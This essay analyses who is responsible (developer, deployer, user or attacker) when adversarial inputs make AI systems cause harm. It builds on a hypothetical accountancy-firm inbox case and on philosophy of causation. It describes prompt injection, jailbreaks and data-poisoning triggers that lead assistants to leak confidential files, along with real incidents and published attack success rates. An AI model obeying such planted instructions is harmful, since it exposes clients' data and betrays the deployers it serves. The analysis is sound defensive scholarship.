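# Who is responsible when an engineered input makes an AI system cause harm: developer, deployer, user and attacker

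## The four parties, the running example and what "responsible" means

Large language models learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Companies build them into services that answer questions, write software, and read and send email. Because a model responds to whatever text reaches it, a person can write text, or alter an image or a file, to make it behave in a way its developers did not want. This is called an adversarial input. When one causes harm, it is hard to say who is to blame, because the person who wrote it could have done little without the people who trained the model, deployed it and gave it its task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as talk), raises the question "Who is at fault?" about one failure. The candidates it lists include the agent itself, the programmers who gave it unrestricted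 access to a computer, and the company whose training left the model vulnerable to the kind of pressure involved.

### The parties

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and releases it. The deployer builds the model into a service and decides what data and tools the service can reach. The user gives the system its task. The input author writes the adversarial input, and is an attacker if the aim is to do harm. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application, so "the AI company" may well be several companies.

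These are roles, and one person or firm can fill two of them. A company that trains a model and sells its own chatbot is both developer and deployer, and an employee who tricks the office assistant is both user and attacker. An input author can also be a well-known firm that the user already does business with and that sees itself as the party under attack. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports on a programmer whose AI agent was running ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official tool. Some of the replies contained instructions, written by Alibaba Cloud, telling the agent to send back details of the programmer's computer and of the agent's own operating instructions. The company described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop, and there is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

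The model is not one of the four parties. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does, so it can have tasks but no moral duties, and it cannot deserve blame. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the question of whether programs that select their own targets might have some of the freedom that responsibility requires. Even if a model could be blameworthy, we would still have to ask whether the people around it were responsible. Porter and colleagues do treat institutions, including companies, as moral agents, but only in the limited sense that an institution's agency comes down to that of its members. On this view, a claim that a developer knew of a danger is a claim about people who worked there.

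### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned data

A jailbreak is an adversarial input that the user writes to get past the model's refusals. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and deployers add their own restrictions. The user knowingly words or disguises a request so that the model complies anyway.

In a prompt injection, an outsider places the adversarial input in material that the model will read while doing someone else's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction. The recruiter has used the model normally and sees nothing unusual. NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed.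 The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text.

Poisoning happens earlier. Developers gather training text from many public sources, and an attacker can plant material where they are likely to collect it. A model trained on the planted text may then behave normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. NIST regards poisoning in general as hard to carry out, since the attacker needs some control over the training data, but it also cites research in which controlling a relatively small part of the data was enough. The best known of the real cases was cruder. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that kept learning from the people who talked to it, and they corrupted it so thoroughly that the company withdrew it within a day.

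### The accountancy firm's inbox

Suppose an accountancy firm runs an email assistant built on a model that a developer trained. The firm, as deployer, connected the assistant to the staff's mailboxes and the folders where client files are kept. An employee asks the assistant to handle the inbox, which contains a message from an outsider with hidden instructions that the employee never sees. The assistant reads the message, finds a client's tax records and sends them to the outsider. The client is the victim, and their only involvement was hiring the firm.

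That is variant A, and attacks of this general kind are realistic. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Cato AI Labs found three ways for an email with hidden instructions to make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data, even if the recipient never opened it. Microsoft has since fixed all three, and Cato knows of no customer who was harmed. Criminals are interested too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found fraudulent emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

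In variant B there is no outsider. The employee wants the client's records, has no business seeing them, and writes a jailbreak to get the assistant to hand them over. User and attacker are now the same person. (Terminology varies here. *AI Insights*, a piece of British government guidance, sorts attacks by what they are after, so that an attempt to get data to which the user has no right counts as prompt injection whoever writes it. For questions of blame it is more useful to sort by author, because an employee who wrote the hostile text and an employee who was deceived by it are in very different moral positions.)

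Variant C begins years before the firm bought the assistant. Someone plants hostile text on a web page, and the developer collects the page along with millions of others and trains the model on them. The finished model has a hidden flaw that makes it send documents to an address the planter controls when an email contains a certain ordinary phrase. Eventually someone who means no harm uses the phrase in an email, and the assistant sends the client's tax records to that address. The planter may never have heard of the firm.

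In variant D, a security researcher works out text that would hijack such an assistant and publishes it as a warning. A stranger copies the text into an email and sends it to the firm. The attacker is the stranger, who intends harm but did not write the input.

Something close to variant D happened in early 2026 to Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Cline had set up the model Claude to sort incoming bug reports, so it was both deployer and user. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the researcher Adnan Khan privately reported on 1 January that a hostile bug report could take over this system, and Cline did not act until Khan went public on 9 February. It then removed the system within half an hour, but deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's software. This version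 did little damage, as the program it installed was harmless, and The Hacker News (2026) gives a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads over about eight hours. The case differs from variant D in that the stranger seems not to have needed the published warning. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft of the credentials, with high confidence, to an unknown person who found Khan's demonstration code in a public repository and used it on 27 January, 26 days after Khan's private report to Cline.

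### Four senses of "responsible"

A client who asks "who is responsible for this?" could mean at least four things. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish the relations that "is responsible for" can express in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

Causal responsibility is the simplest kind. A is causally responsible for O if A was a cause of it, even if not the only or main one. On the familiar but-for test, A caused the harm if it would not have happened without what A did. Porter and colleagues prefer a slightly wider test from legal theory, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The two tests differ if two outsiders happen to send the firm equally effective emails on the same morning. Neither email is a but-for cause of the leak, because the leak would have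 happened without it. But each is a necessary element of a sufficient set, made up of that email, the assistant, its access to the files and the employee's request. The wider test seems right here, since it would be odd if a second attacker made both attackers causally irrelevant.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, which people usually call their responsibilities. It exists before anything goes wrong. The firm has a duty to keep its clients' affairs confidential, and the employee has to get through the mail. The assistant has a role only in the limited sense that sorting the inbox is its task. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to the circumstances, achievable, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the firm had told its staff to check every action the assistant took, while also expecting them to clear several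 hundred messages a day, it would have given them a responsibility they could not meet.

Liability is what a party can be made to pay or suffer for a harm. For negligence in common-law countries, Porter and colleagues list a duty of care owed to the claimant, a breach of that duty, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind that the duty covers. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's my role?* that a party can be liable without being at fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. So a court order for the firm to compensate the client would not settle how badly the firm behaved. They add that this sort of liability does not require the party who pays to have helped cause the harm. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which lists causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, and the later statement is the safer one.

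The remaining sense is moral responsibility, the relation to an outcome that makes a person a fitting target of blame if the outcome is bad. Porter and colleagues divide it into attributability and accountability. An outcome is attributable to someone who brought it about through their own voluntary agency, and it is then reasonable to ask that person for their reasons. They are accountable for it, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people generally owe each other. This distinction matters for developers. If a developer releases a model knowing that some attack will eventually succeed, but has done everything anyone could reasonably ask to prevent it, the client can fairly demand an explanation but may have no grounds for anger after hearing it.

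We need to specify the O in the formula as carefully as the A. The employee is responsible for asking the assistant to handle the inbox, and the firm is responsible for connecting the assistant to the client files, but neither fact makes them responsible for the leak. A party that is responsible for a decision is also responsible for the harm that followed only if some further condition is met.

### Three conditions

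Porter and colleagues list cause, control and knowledge as the conditions for attributing an outcome to someone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* names only freedom and knowledge as the traditional requirements, but it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible for an outcome they contributed nothing to.

A party meets the causal condition if it contributed to the harm. In variant A all four did. If the model, the connection to the files, the employee's request or the outsider's email had been missing, the tax records would have stayed where they were. The condition therefore does little to tell the parties apart, and having been part of the causal chain is weak grounds for blame on its own.

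The control condition rules out more parties, because it requires that a party could, in practice, have chosen not to be a cause. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented accident at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is on course to hit another vessel but loses the connection before sending the order to turn, and the collision kills several sailors. The missing order is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no means of giving it (though there might have been time to raise an alarm). In the inbox case, the employee is in a similar position once the assistant has started work, because the assistant sends the records out before there is anything to notice. The firm had control earlier, when it decided whether an assistant that reads mail from strangers should also be able to open client files and send them out.

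The knowledge condition requires that the party was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The developer in variant A could not have known about this email, this outsider or this client, but it could certainly have known that people write emails of this kind and that models sometimes act on them. Whether that is enough depends on how specifically one describes the consequence the developer had to foresee, and much of the disagreement about developers is about how specific that description should be. The developer could not have foreseen the theft of this client's records, but given enough customers, it was close to certain that somebody's confidential data would leave through a hijacked assistant.

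The conditions determine who can be blamed, but not whether responsibility comes in degrees or whether the outsider's guilt reduces the firm's responsibility.

### Three neighbouring cases

Suppose no one had written anything to make the assistant send out the tax records, and it did so because training had left it with an aim of its own that the leak served. There would be no attacker, and attention would turn to how the developer trained and tested the model. Variant C can look the same from the outside, because there too the model already has the harmful tendency when the firm receives it. But in variant C a person put the tendency there on purpose, and that person is a candidate for blame however long ago they did it.

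In plain misuse, someone uses an AI system to do wrong without defeating a safeguard. If the employee were entitled to open the records, asked for them and then sold them, the assistant would have done nothing that its developer or the firm had tried to prevent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes operators who deploy an agent in order to do harm, such as one that conducts romance scams with hundreds of victims at a time. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a user asks a model to "demonstrate" that some treatment works and then presents the result as an impartial review of the evidence. The user remains responsible for the deception, although the paper does not put the whole burden on users. In such cases, one can ask whether the developer should have offered the capability at all, but not whether it should have made the model harder to fool.

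People most readily compare such cases to malfunctions, but a malfunction has no wrongdoer of this kind. Porter and colleagues' ship hits the other vessel because salt has covered its cameras and its software cannot make out what is ahead. In a real case from 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but was the only party to face criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. No one in either case wanted a collision or deliberately caused one. An email whose wording accidentally confused the assistant would belong with these cases. In variant A, however, the outsider worded the email deliberately, and the assistant read it accurately, found the right file and sent it to the right address.

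## How a model can work as trained and still be turned to harm

"Worked as trained" has at least three meanings, and after a successful prompt injection the phrase can be true in one sense and false in the others. In the inbox case, the developer could tell the client that its model worked as trained, the client could reply that nobody trains an assistant to send tax records to strangers, and both might be right.

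### Objective, hopes and rules

Saying that a model works as trained can mean that it met its training objective. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve a score. In the first and longest stage, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In later stages, it measures how good people or other programs judge the model's replies to be, which depends largely on whether the replies follow instructions. In every stage, training raises the average score across the developer's training examples. A model can have a very high average and still do something terrible on inputs that are rare or absent in those examples. Ordinary users seldom come across such inputs, but an attacker can search for them and needs to find only one to cause harm.

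"Worked as trained" can also mean that the model did what its developer hoped. The developer of the firm's assistant wanted it to serve the firm and its staff, not the outsider. But a developer who hopes that no attack will succeed may still expect three in a hundred to succeed, and only the expectation is evidence of what the developer knew.

Or the phrase can mean that the model followed its developer's published rules. OpenAI, for example, ranks instructions by priority. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document that accompanies a model) uses this ranking to define attacks. A "direct" prompt injection is a kind of jailbreak, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. An "indirect" one arrives through a tool, like the outsider's email.

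When the assistant in variant A sends out the client's records, it violates any sensible ranking of this kind, because instructions in a stranger's email should not outrank the firm's. The developer didn't want this either. Yet the model may have met its training objective as well as any model on the market, and it followed a clearly worded instruction, which the later stages of training rewarded.

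That last claim needs qualifying, because developers now train on attacks too. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its models so that it could fix them before wider release. If training penalised obeying planted instructions, an assistant that obeys one has made a mistake by the standard of its own training objective. The model as a whole may still have met that objective, just as a student who scores 97% has passed the exam despite some wrong answers. So "worked as trained" may be true of the model without being a good description of the particular reply. The more a developer trains against injection, the less the phrase excuses any one leak.

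Variant C, the planted web page, best fits the first meaning because the model learned what was in its training text. A model can also follow the developer's published rules and still do something that nobody at the developer wanted. For example, the rules might require the model to believe staff who say they have permission to see a file. If the employee in variant B lies about having permission, an assistant that hands over the records is following the rules.

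### Instructions and data in one stream

When the employee asks the assistant to handle the inbox, the firm's software combines the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the emails into one text, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens. The model then computes a likely continuation, one token at a time. If the continuation has the form of a command to open a file or send a message, the surrounding software carries it out. Deployers can put labels around an email to mark it as material to read, not instructions to follow. This helps, but the labels are more text in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them also comes from training.

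David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Visitors to a website could type database commands into a form, and the database would run them. Programmers eventually learned to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database could never run the text as a command. Such attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Language models have no similar way to separate instructions from data. Labelling the data, training the model to favour the real instructions and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

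If the developer trained the model to ignore every instruction it finds in an email, the assistant would be no use to the accountants. Clients write things like "please send me a copy of last year's return", and the employee wants the assistant to act on that. The client's request and the outsider's may look much the same. They differ in who is asking and what that person has a right to, and the wording of an email is poor evidence of either.

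### The confused deputy

This problem is an old one in computer science. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same folder. A user with no right to touch those records asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file as the destination. The compiler worked exactly as its programmers had written it, and it destroyed the records. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it held authority from one party, took a request from another, and had no way to determine whose authority it was using.

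Programmers can prevent an ordinary confused deputy by making each request carry the authority of the person who made it. Hardy's compiler would then have tried to open the billing file with the user's own permissions, and the computer would have refused. This fix requires the deputy to keep different people's requests apart, which a language model cannot reliably do. This is why David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls such models "inherently confusable". He recommends that designers plan for the attacks that will get through by assuming that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can operate, and asking how bad that would be. Filters for known hostile phrases achieve little, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Buyers should distrust any product whose maker promises to stop injection altogether. If a system's security "cannot tolerate the remaining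 risk", he concludes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

For the accountancy firm, the test is whether it would let a stranger search the client files and send messages from the staff's accounts. It would not, so David C's advice is that the firm should probably not use an assistant for this job unless it limits what the assistant can do with strangers' mail.

David C, writing about current models, says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection. The argument would not apply to a model with a real boundary between instructions and data. It also does not establish how often attacks succeed, which might be very rarely.

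People can also be tricked into misusing the access they have been given. Fraudsters talk clerks into sending out confidential files every day, yet nobody concludes that accountants should stop employing clerks. The possibility of being tricked therefore does not seem enough to make relying on a model unreasonable. But clerks differ in what they fall for, whereas if two firms use the same model, wording that works against one has a good chance of working against the other. An attacker can also try thousands of versions with almost no effort.

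### Pictures that fool classifiers

Researchers had met a similar puzzle some years earlier in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures by what they show. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had previously labelled correctly by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. Many researchers saw these adversarial examples as a defect, perhaps a blind spot caused by too little data.

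Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every image. Some features might be useful but not robustly useful. A classifier that relied on them would perform well in normal use, but an attacker could make them point to the wrong label with changes that nobody sees.

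To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a collection so that a trained classifier would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Nearly all the new labels were wrong to a human eye, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. They trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored about 63%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. In a harder version, where relying on what people could see in the training pictures would systematically lead to the wrong class, it still scored about 44%. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so they must have carried real information about the classes.

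On this account, a classifier that misclassifies an adversarial example is doing what training rewarded, which is to use any pattern that predicts the label. Nobody had restricted it to the patterns that people see. The account covers only some cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran's 2019 reply, presents adversarial examples that contain no such predictive patterns. But the cases it does cover are enough to show that a system can be fooled without having learned anything false.

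In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner considers two accounts of what these features are. They may be real patterns that humans cannot perceive, in which case scientists could learn something from them. Or they may be artefacts of the way networks process images, much as lens flare in a photograph comes from the camera. An artefact can still be informative to someone who understands how it arises. Neither account involves a malfunction, and this matters for blame. If the features are real patterns, the mistake was to assume that the classifier relies on the same features that people do. If they are artefacts, they result from a method that the developer chose, and a competent developer can be expected to learn about them.

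In both the classifier and inbox cases, the attacker fakes a cue that is normally reliable. Most instructions that reach an office assistant come from people who are entitled to give them, so a model that acts on instructions will usually be doing the right thing. The comparison is imperfect because the pattern that fools a classifier means nothing to a person, whereas the outsider's instruction is probably in plain English, and the employee would have understood it at once if it had been visible.

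### How often attacks succeed now

Published success rates for prompt injection in 2026 range from well under 1% to more than 90%, depending on the model, the setting and who did the testing. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests from August, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate against the same model was 33.3% in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor.

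PromptArmor tests models on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. It adds attacks modelled on real ones that its staff have found, tries each five times, and checks whether the attacker achieved something serious, such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The newest models do much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The highest rate was 91.4%, against Grok 4.5. The margins of error for the leading models are roughly two to four percentage points, small enough to distinguish Gemini 4 Carbon from Fable 5.2 but not Fable 5.2 from GPT-6 Astra. PromptArmor advertises its high success rates and has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, while developers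 have a commercial reason to report few.

The developers' own figures for attack success are lower. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released in October, resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and, by a research blog's reading of the system card, 97.13% of indirect ones. About 4% of indirect attacks succeeded against its sibling, GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's figures for coding are lower still. Digital Applied (2026) reports that attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 when it was writing code, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result to date on a prompt injection benchmark run by the outside company Gray Swan.

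An attack's success rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its rate on another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have replaced. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model was operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

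The second set of numbers also shows that repeated attempts were far from independent. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would have been 1 − 0.822ⁿ, which passes 78.6% at the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate actually took up to 200 attempts, because attacks succeeded quickly in some situations and failed every time in others. An attacker with one target may therefore never succeed, but an attacker who does not care which firm is the victim has a much better chance, because some firm will be vulnerable.

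That is the outsider's position if any accountancy firm will do. If 3% of such emails work and the outsider writes to a thousand firms that use the same sort of assistant, the expected number of leaks is thirty. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments and not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic notes. Real attackers may be less skilled than OpenAI's automated one. Real firms may have other defences, but they may also be more exposed. Cross reports that in simulated environments OpenAI's testers found injections that made an agent copy the hostile text into its own replies and files, where other agents would read it. If that happened to the accountancy firm's assistant, the next victim would receive the attack from accountants they had good reason to trust.

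OpenAI acknowledges that its latest models had already saturated the earlier robustness tests in common use. A deployer who relied on those tests would have seen a near-perfect score, even though the models still had weaknesses that the tests didn't detect.

### Who answered for real cases

Two incidents from 2025 ended very differently for the people exposed. The first, EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email extract confidential data without the recipient doing anything. It exposed every organisation using the product in the affected way. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers and said that no customers had been harmed. It listed the flaw in the public register of software vulnerabilities as a fault in its own product, and did not blame the people who received the emails or the organisations that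 had connected Copilot to their files. But the repair closed only one route. Cato AI Labs later found three more in the same assistant, which shows that the underlying weakness remained.

The second incident was a jailbreak. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group of hackers had bypassed Claude's refusals and used its coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the organisations and informed the authorities. It blamed the hackers, whom it identified with high confidence as sponsored by the Chinese state, and defended its decision to keep developing such models, arguing that defenders need the same abilities. That defence may be sound, but it concerns only whether Anthropic should offer the capability. Neither the defence nor blaming the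 hackers settles whether Anthropic had done enough to keep the refusals from failing.

Sometimes an ordinary bug is to blame. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for connecting models to other software. According to Cross, the way the framework matched the model's output to tools meant that a prompt injection could make it run unauthorised code. These were mistakes in conventional software, which programmers could find and correct. The usual questions about a defective product therefore apply: who wrote the faulty code, who should have checked it and how quickly they fixed it.

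The accountancy firm's leak may not have involved any such mistake. An engineer could check every part of the assistant and find it working as designed. Every copy of the model had the weakness from the start, and people in the industry had been writing about it since 2022.

The developer also could not have removed the weakness quickly. *AI Insights* points out that new versions of a model take a long time to train and test, so developers cannot patch them overnight as they do other software. It adds that safeguards seldom transfer completely from one model or vendor to another. A firm therefore cannot use last year's test results to judge this year's assistant. The guidance makes both "creators and consumers" responsible for evaluating these systems, but does not say how much responsibility falls on each.

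Because nothing malfunctioned, blame for the leak has to depend on what people knew about the weakness and what they chose to do despite it. The outsider knew about it and used it. The developer also knew, since developers measure it. Two public OpenAI documents, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), each have a section on prompt injection. The accountancy firm could have read documents like these before it connected the assistant to its clients' files. The employee who asked for help with the inbox had probably never heard of prompt injection, and the client may not have known that the firm used an assistant at all.

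## Is responsibility a fixed amount to be divided?

When the client complains, the accountancy firm may reply that nearly all the responsibility lies with the outsider who wrote the email. This assumes that if the outsider has most of the responsibility, little can be left for anyone else. The developer could make the same argument, and add that the firm bears most of the remaining responsibility.

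In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to the idea that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, which the people responsible have to divide among themselves. If that were true, he argued, wrongdoers could reduce their own responsibility by inviting more people to take part. Alex Kaiserman developed the objection in 2021 and named the mistake the pie fallacy. He finds it in ordinary talk of "sharing" and "shifting" responsibility, and in a therapy exercise in which people who feel guilty about an event draw a pie chart and give slices to everyone else involved.

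Zimmerman and Kaiserman hold instead that how responsible you are for an outcome depends only on facts about you, the outcome and the relations between the two. Kaiserman calls this view individualism. On this view, other people can affect your responsibility only by changing those facts. Suppose someone drugs the employee, who loses all self-control and forwards the tax records to a stranger. The employee is not responsible because they had lost control, and they would have the same excuse if a pharmacist had supplied the drug by an innocent mistake.

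### Three dimensions

Kaiserman treats the familiar conditions for responsibility, which are cause, control and knowledge, as three dimensions that each come in degrees. The causal dimension is how much the person's act contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how sensitive the person was to reasons for and against the act. For example, a kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the owner's loss but is not responsible for it. The epistemic dimension is how far the person could foresee the outcome.

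None of the three refers to how responsible anyone else is. They also don't determine how much blame a person deserves, because that depends on their duties too. For example, you can be fully responsible for the position of your own hand without deserving praise or blame for it.

### One bullet or two

Kaiserman tests individualism on three cases. In One Assassin, A shoots V, and the bullet is enough to kill him. In Two Assassins, A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been enough. In Hardy Victim, A and B both shoot V, but he is so tough that killing him takes two bullets, and neither assassin knows this.

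Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that A is just as responsible in Two Assassins as in One Assassin, since B's presence doesn't change what A's bullet does. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility for V's death, A would be less responsible in Two Assassins because B would have a share. So for anyone who shares the intuition, this pair of cases is enough to refute the pie picture.

Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about Hardy Victim. Zimmerman thinks that A is equally responsible in all three cases. Any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as there being no wall in the way and the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. In Hardy Victim, B's shot is one of those conditions, and Zimmerman sees no reason why that should matter. Kaiserman replies that when we ask who is responsible, we treat some conditions, such as the missing wall, as background and others, such as B's shot, as causes.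 On this view, A's shot was only part of what caused the death, so A is less responsible for it than in One Assassin.

This reduction doesn't commit the pie fallacy, because it doesn't depend on B's guilt. A's responsibility would be reduced by just as much if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident. Kaiserman also allows that A may deserve as much blame in Hardy Victim as in the other cases, since A expected one bullet to be enough.

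The inbox case resembles Hardy Victim, except that the harm needed four contributions rather than two. On Kaiserman's view, whether this reduces anyone's responsibility depends on which of the contributions count as background. Following the philosopher J. L. Mackie, he holds that this depends partly on what is normal and proper. It is normal for an employee to ask for help with the mail, so the request can probably be background. If the firm could have made the assistant ask for confirmation before sending a file to a new address but did not, the missing step is also background if firms reasonably do without it, but a cause if the firm ought to have had it. Anyone who wants to measure the firm's contribution must therefore already have a view about whether the firm did something wrong, so the measurement cannot settle that question.

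### Why compensation adds up

Suppose the leak costs the client £30,000. If the outsider pays £20,000, the firm owes at most £10,000, because the client would otherwise profit from the leak. Compensation is therefore a fixed amount to be divided. When a court finds one party 70% at fault, it is usually dividing compensation in this way.

Blame, unlike compensation, has no fixed total. Even if the client is right to be angry with the outsider, they have no less reason to be angry with the firm. If the police never find the outsider, the firm may have to pay more, but it will not have behaved any worse. (Kaiserman notes that most people think what one party should pay depends on how responsible the others are, though he has argued elsewhere that even this is wrong.) The pie picture may appeal to people partly because they use the word "responsible" for both blame and compensation.

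### Does causation come in degrees?

We can compare how responsible people are without treating responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The client might still want to know whether the firm is more responsible than the developer, and a natural way to answer is to compare how much each contributed to the leak. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), states this idea as a principle called Proportionality: other things being equal, the more a person's act contributed to an outcome, the more responsible the person is for it.

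It is hard to say what contributing "more" means. Bernstein asks whether each assassin contributes more in Two Assassins or in Hardy Victim. One answer is Two Assassins, because either bullet alone was enough to kill V, whereas in Hardy Victim it took both. Another is Hardy Victim, because each assassin could have saved V by not shooting, which neither could do in Two Assassins. Bernstein shows the appeal of this second answer with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. One refuses, and the children live. It seems that the refusal made all the difference, and that pressing the button would have too. Bernstein finds no principled way to choose between the two answers.

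The main theories of causation do not help much. One theory holds that causes transfer energy to their effects, which provides degrees of causation, but the wrong ones. If two soldiers launch a weapon together, the one who presses the button by dancing on it would contribute more than the one who uses a finger. A scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test would contribute more than the politician who breaks into the control system and fires it. In the inbox case, this measure would give the developer, with its data centres, a far larger contribution than an outsider who typed a few lines. The simple but-for theory provides no degrees, since the leak either would or would not have happened without a given act.

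Bernstein points out that even with a good measure, Proportionality would make responsibility partly a matter of luck. The assassins don't control whether their victim is hardy. Similarly, how much the outsider's email contributed might depend on whether some other criminal happened to write to the firm that morning.

Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, concludes that causation has no degrees and only appears to. Sartorio's own summary, *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, illustrates this with a dish made mostly of black beans, which any other beans could have replaced, and a little cilantro, which nothing else could. The beans contribute more if we go by how close each ingredient comes to being sufficient for the dish, but the cilantro contributes more if we go by how close each comes to being necessary. Sartorio thinks it makes no sense to ask which contributes more overall. We can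 compare the causes of the leak in the same way. If a dozen other criminals were about to send similar emails, the outsider's email was as replaceable as the beans, while the firm's decision to give the assistant access to client files was not.

Others think Sartorio gives up too soon. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends degrees of causation against both Sartorio and Zimmerman. Much of everyday thought relies on them, and one of the paper's examples is the question of which of two factories did more to pollute a river. Joshua Goh's reply to Sartorio, *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023), argues that Sartorio has not done enough to show that the appearance of degrees is an illusion.

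Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs offer the most detailed defence. They argue that if degrees of causation are to bear on responsibility, they should measure how close each cause comes to being sufficient for the outcome. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill the fish in a river, and company A dumps nine units while company B dumps one. Both acts are necessary, so a measure based on necessity gives both companies the top score, yet A seems more responsible. Now suppose A and B each dump ten units, and a third company then does the same. By a measure based on necessity, A's contribution shrinks because of the third company, which looks like the pie fallacy. Measuring closeness to sufficiency avoids both results.

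It also answers the causal half of Bernstein's puzzle, because each assassin contributes more in Two Assassins than in Hardy Victim. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs do not infer that the assassins in Two Assassins are more responsible, because responsibility is proportional to causal contribution only when other things are equal. Here they are not equal, since each assassin in Hardy Victim could have prevented the death and deserves extra blame for not doing so. This seems to explain correctly why the two cases are puzzling.

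Closeness to sufficiency is much less useful for ranking the parties to the leak. Suppose that a hostile email has a 3% chance of working against an assistant with no confirmation step, and that such an assistant receives a hundred of them a year. If the attempts were independent (real ones are not), the chance of at least one leak in the year would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Leaving out the confirmation step would then come about thirty times closer to being sufficient for a leak than sending any one email does, but nobody would conclude that the firm is thirty times as responsible as the thief.

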